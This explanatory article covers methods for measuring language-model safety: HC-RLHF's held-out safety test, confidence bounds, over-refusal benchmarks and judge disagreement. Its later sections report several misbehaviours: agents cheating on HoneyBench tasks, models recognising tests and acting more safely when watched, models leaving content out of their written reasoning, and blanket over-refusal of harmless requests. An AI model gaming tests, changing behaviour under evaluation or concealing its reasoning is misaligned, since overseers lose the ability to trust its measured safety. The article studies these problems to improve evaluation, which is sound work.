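A developer who tests many versions of a model and releases the one with the best score can't rely on that score. Suppose 20 versions each have a true violation rate of 0.3%, and each is tested on a different set of 1,000 prompts. The chance that at least one version produces no violations in its test is 64%.

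High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF) avoids this by keeping some prompts for a single test after training. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues introduced it in June 2025 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. Use the training set to train a candidate policy under a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost limit.
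3. Sample the candidate's responses to the safety set, score them with the cost model, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is within the limit, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

In the last case, the developer might keep the base model or collect more data.

For $m$ responses with average cost $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, the upper bound is

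$$U = \bar C + \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error and $t$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. The experiments used $\delta = 0.1$ and a safety set of 4,000. If the costs have a standard deviation of 10, the margin is 0.2, so the candidate passes a threshold of zero with a measured average of −0.2 or lower. With only 100 responses, it would need −1.3 or lower.

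During training, the limit is $\bar C + K s \le d$. The factor $K$ allows for chance in both the training batch, of size $B$, and the safety set:

$$K = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues chose the multiples 4 and 2 by experiment. Training needs the extra caution because it checks the policy against the same prompts many times, which can make the policy look safer than it is. With a batch of 128 and a standard deviation of 10, $K$ is about 0.5, and training aims for an average cost of about −5. That is far below what the final test requires, so most candidates should pass.

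The theorem guarantees that the method returns a policy over the limit with probability at most $\delta$. This is because a policy over the limit can pass only if the upper bound $U$ falls below its true average cost, and a valid 90% bound does that at most 10% of the time. The argument assumes that the average of the safety-set costs is normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of responses.

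In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, every candidate passed the test and none exceeded the limit on a larger set of prompts. The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

HC-RLHF also did better than Safe RLHF when a language model compared their responses to 100 prompts. It won 55 comparisons for helpfulness and lost 30, and it won 46 for harmlessness and lost 29. The evidence for better harmlessness is weaker, because chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time if the two models were equally harmless. The judge was GPT-4 according to the main text but GPT-4o-mini according to the appendix, and the choice of judge could affect the results.

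### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the average learned cost, so it doesn't rule out safety compensation. A policy with an average cost of −5 and a standard deviation of 10 just meets the pessimistic limit in the example above. If its costs are roughly bell-shaped, 31% of its responses have a cost above zero.

A cost of zero also may not mark the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, because Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons. They left out the safety-label terms, which they describe as artificially inflating the costs of harmful responses, but the model needs those terms to place the boundary at zero. Passing at a threshold of zero therefore supports the claim about learned average cost but gives little evidence of how many responses people would call unsafe.

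The guarantee also applies to the whole procedure, including runs that end with "no solution found", which count as safe. If a developer's training always produces policies slightly over the limit, up to 10% of them could pass the test, and every model the developer released would be over the limit. If ten such policies are each tested on a new safety set, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 65%. A developer who plans several attempts should therefore use a smaller $\delta$ for each.

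The 30 trials are consistent with the theorem but are a weak test of it. None failed, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, just under the 10% the theorem allows. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials would have had the same result without it. A better experiment would use candidates close to the safety limit and count how often the test rejects the unsafe ones. The theorem also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training, which the paper acknowledges may not hold.

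Holding back a safety set is still a good idea, and a developer can apply it to human labels instead of learned costs. The choice of statistical bound then matters a lot. Suppose people label 4,000 held-out responses and find none of them unsafe. These are the upper limits on the violation rate at 90% confidence:

| Bound | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Student's t, as in the main method | 0% |
| Hoeffding's inequality, an alternative in the paper's appendix | 1.7% |
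| Exact binomial | 0.06% |

The t-based limit is wrong because the labels are all the same, so their standard deviation is zero. Hoeffding's inequality is valid but requires more prompts than necessary when violations are rare. The exact binomial calculation behind the 3,000-prompt rule is the right choice for yes-or-no labels.

### Measuring refusals as well

A model that refuses everything would pass all of these tests, but it would also refuse to help someone locked out of their car. A developer therefore has to report both the model's violation rate and how often it refuses harmless requests.

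XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look harmful. Their results have sampling error. SafeDPO's refusal rate of 12.4% on XSTest comes from 31 of 250 prompts, so the true rate for prompts of this kind is probably between 9% and 17%. That is clearly worse than Safe RLHF's 3.2%. But SACPO refused six prompts and P-SACPO refused three, which is too small a difference to rank them.

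These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users get refusals. The rates are most useful for comparing models, or for checking whether a stricter threshold has made a model worse at distinguishing dangerous requests from innocent ones.

Refusals and violations can be hard to separate when the same judge measures both. Zhou and colleagues note that safer models refused more harmless prompts in OR-Bench, but that judge models produced both the safety and refusal scores. If a judge treats a cautious tone as a sign of both safety and refusal, it will exaggerate the trade-off.

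Counting refusals also misses answers that appear to comply but leave out everything useful. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree* therefore uses separate questions about refusal, safety and helpfulness, and about whether the response gives warnings and explains its answer. Hardly any responses to its advice prompts were refusals, but the judges disagreed widely about which responses were safe, and a refusal rate would not have shown that disagreement.

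### Benchmarks in 2026

Research on constrained training still relies mostly on HarmBench and JailbreakBench to test responses to harmful requests, and on XSTest and OR-Bench to test responses to harmless ones. Recent scores on the two kinds of benchmark need to be read together, because a developer who reports only one can change which model ranks first. In the 2026 tests by Cherednichenko and Klypa, DPO blocked more HarmBench attacks than Suan but refused about eight times as many of OR-Bench's harmless prompts.

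Newer benchmarks such as AIR-Bench, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench cover more kinds of harm. But according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, they still treat refusal as the only desired response. So they are a poor fit for models trained to give safe partial answers, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.

Small differences in rank deserve little weight. Zhou and colleagues compared four models on their JailbreakBench replies and found that the model ranked safest depended on the judge. Resampling the replies often changed which model ranked safest, even with the same judge.

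Other benchmarks test what a model does as an agent. HoneyBench, which is still in development, gives agents tasks with tempting ways to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. On most of the tasks, Fable 5.2 hardly cheated.

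### Models that recognise tests

The low score may not mean that Fable 5.2 is more honest. peralice took one task on which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also still cheated on a programming task that wasn't designed as a trap but had exploitable flaws. peralice calls the work very tentative, because it took only a couple of days and peralice chose the line that seemed most likely to have an effect. But the drop is large, and this kind of change would make a benchmark score misleading.

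The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than expected. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

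A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring the effect. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema argues that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much.

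A small example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 2% of harmful requests in ordinary use, but to only 0.1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 96% of test prompts, the measured rate is

$$0.96 \times 0.1\% + 0.04 \times 2\% = 0.18\%,$$

less than a tenth of the rate in use. More prompts would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The bias could also go the other way, if a model complies with a harmful request because it thinks the situation isn't real.

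Reading a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is becoming a less reliable check. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found recent models better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps, including some that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

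This evidence concerns the most capable models, and a model like Alpaca-7B is unlikely to behave differently when researchers test it. For a frontier model, a developer can run the same prompts with and without cues that suggest a test and compare the violation rates. A difference shows that the model responds to those cues, but equal rates don't rule out a response to other cues.

Sampling real conversations avoids most of the problem, because the prompts are the ones users send. The developer can release the model to a small group first, have a judge screen the conversations, and ask people to read random samples of both flagged and unflagged responses. If the violation rate is well above the one measured before release, the test prompts were too easy, the model behaved differently on them than on real prompts, or both.
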